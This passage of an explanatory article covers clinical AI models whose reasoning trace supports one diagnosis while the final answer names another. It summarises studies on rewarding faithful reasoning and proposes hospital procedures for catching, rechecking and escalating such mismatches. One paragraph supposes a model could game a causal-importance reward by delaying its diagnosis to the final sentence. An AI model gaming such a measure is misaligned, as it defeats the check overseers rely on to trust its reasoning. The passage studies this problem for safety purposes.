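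The separation is weaker in *CORA*. Cao and colleagues trained their reward model on GPT-5's labels, and GPT-5 seems to have measured the results too. They report that inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes sharply, such as from 30.2% to 5.0% on visual puzzles. It rose in the other three, in one case from 10.1% to 15.1%.

None of these safeguards shows that the rationale influenced the diagnosis. A grounded, consistent rationale could satisfy every judge even if the model would have selected the same diagnosis without it.

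Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, try to reward influence itself. They cut a trace off after each token and record how likely the model's final answer is at that point. If $p_k$ is the probability after the first *k* of *T* tokens, their measure is

$$\text{Causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

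where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model is already 95% sure of embolism before the trace and 97% sure after it, the score will be close to zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when it sees both the reasoning and the question. The researchers first remove explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning.

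When training rewarded only the outcome, causal importance fell in 19 of 40 reasoning tasks and sufficiency in 17. Both improved when Yu and colleagues also rewarded them, and accuracy stayed about the same. A small amount of supervised training on good traces beforehand helped too.

The tasks weren't medical, and the main results come from a model with 3 billion parameters. A model might also be able to game the causal measure by leaving the diagnosis open until the final sentence of its trace, even if the argument before that sentence had no effect. The sufficiency reward should make this harder, since the other model has to reach the answer without that sentence. No medical study appears to have trained a model with such a reward.

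### Saving and checking the original output

Training can make mismatches rarer, but a hospital still needs to decide what its software should do when one appears. No published study seems to have tested a complete procedure for handling them, so any evidence for individual steps comes from related problems.

The software should first save the trace and the answer exactly as the model wrote them, with the model version and settings, and hold any order or record entry that depends on the diagnosis. There is no direct evidence that these steps improve care. But the hospital needs the originals to compare them later with the confirmed diagnosis and learn whether its model's answers or its rationales are right more often.

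A program can then check for simple errors: whether the two diagnoses are synonyms, whether it read the right field, whether the trace hit its token limit, and whether the option letter matches the disease name. If the program misread the output, it can correct the reading and log the change. If the model wrote "C, pneumonia" when C is embolism, the program can't determine which diagnosis to record and should ask the model again for the disease by name. ACRE's shuffling results show that option letters cause problems for video models, but nobody appears to have measured how many medical mismatches they explain.

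### Asking the model again

When the trace supports embolism but the model answers "pneumonia", the software can rerun only the answer step with the original trace, or rerun the whole case. If the model answers "embolism" nearly every time it is given the trace, the original "pneumonia" was probably a one-off error or an effect of random sampling. Rerunning the whole case shows whether the model produces the same argument again. Neither prompt should mention the first answer or a doctor's suspicion, because models tend to adopt opinions stated in the prompt.

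Asking the model to think harder is unlikely to be a reliable fix. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 prompting techniques, from direct answers to several rounds of verification, on seven open-weight models. The study was preregistered, but it is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. The techniques did significantly better than a baseline in 52 of 176 comparisons and significantly worse in 54. Repeated verification lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average. These figures cover ordinary questions, and models might respond differently when their first output contains a mismatch.

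### Comparing repeated answers

Repeated answers are more useful as a warning. Eryılmaz and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how widely the answers spread, using entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of runs that gave answer *a*. Ten identical answers give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two diagnoses gives 0.69.

Spending the same ten runs on a majority vote improved accuracy by only 0.15 points. The disagreement between the runs did help to identify wrong answers, though how much depended on the task:

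| Dataset | AUROC for detecting wrong answers | Accuracy gain after withholding the least certain half |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Disagreement between a model's repeated answers was the weakest warning of error on the emergency patients, the task closest to a bedside decision, where it was little better than chance. The models' repeated answers agreed at a rate of 0.79 when they were wrong and 0.83 when they were right. An error that a model repeats every time produces no disagreement. Eryılmaz and colleagues therefore recommend using disagreement to decide which cases need review, but never treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

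Checking for mismatches could catch some of the errors that this method misses. If the model selects pneumonia for the invented patient in all ten runs but its rationales support embolism, the answers agree perfectly, yet every output contains a mismatch. Conversely, if the rationale and answer are both embolism in five runs and both pneumonia in the other five, the answers disagree across runs, but no single output contains a mismatch. The study scored only the answers, so it doesn't show how much combining the two checks would help.

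### Why software shouldn't silently use the stated diagnosis

Software could automatically change "pneumonia" to "embolism" when the rationale makes a good case for embolism. Some results seem to support this. Huang and colleagues report that Video-R1-7B, a video-reasoning model, combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer in 18.4% of its MMVU outputs, and incorrect reasoning with a right answer in only 2.5%. If every correct reasoning trace identified the right option, replacing each answer with the one its reasoning supported would have raised accuracy from 62.9% to about 79%.

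Cao and colleagues found the opposite in their visual tasks, where the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion when the two disagreed. This makes sense for models whose training rewarded only the answer.

In *CLARITY*'s legal results, the model with the outcome-only reward produced 650 inconsistent outputs. The answer was correct in 285 of them, and replacing it with the trace's conclusion would have made all 285 wrong. Replacement would have corrected as many answers as it spoiled only if the trace's conclusion had been correct in 285 of the other 365 outputs, or 78%. In medicine, too, the answer can correct an error in the trace, as in MamaReason's osteosarcoma case.

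Replacement also hides the problem. The output would look consistent, so the doctor would get no warning, and the hospital's measured mismatch rate would fall to zero even if the diagnoses got worse.

### Withholding the diagnosis or involving a clinician

If the conflict remains after these checks, the software shouldn't act on either diagnosis. The gains from withholding uncertain answers offer some indirect support for this, but they apply only to the questions the models still answered. In that study, half of all questions went unanswered, and someone would have to handle them. Withholding only the cases with a mismatch would usually leave far fewer to handle, though no study has measured how much that would improve accuracy.

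Where a clinician is available, the screen should show both diagnoses, the findings cited for each and a link to the original trace, and let the clinician enter a third diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of display. It may lead doctors to reject correct diagnoses, as they tend to do when they see no support for an answer. The alert should therefore prompt a fresh look at the chart without implying that the selected diagnosis is wrong.

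For the invented patient, the alert could show that the model selected pneumonia, that its reasoning supports pulmonary embolism, and that the antibiotic order is on hold. The alert should go to a doctor immediately, because an untreated embolism can kill within hours.
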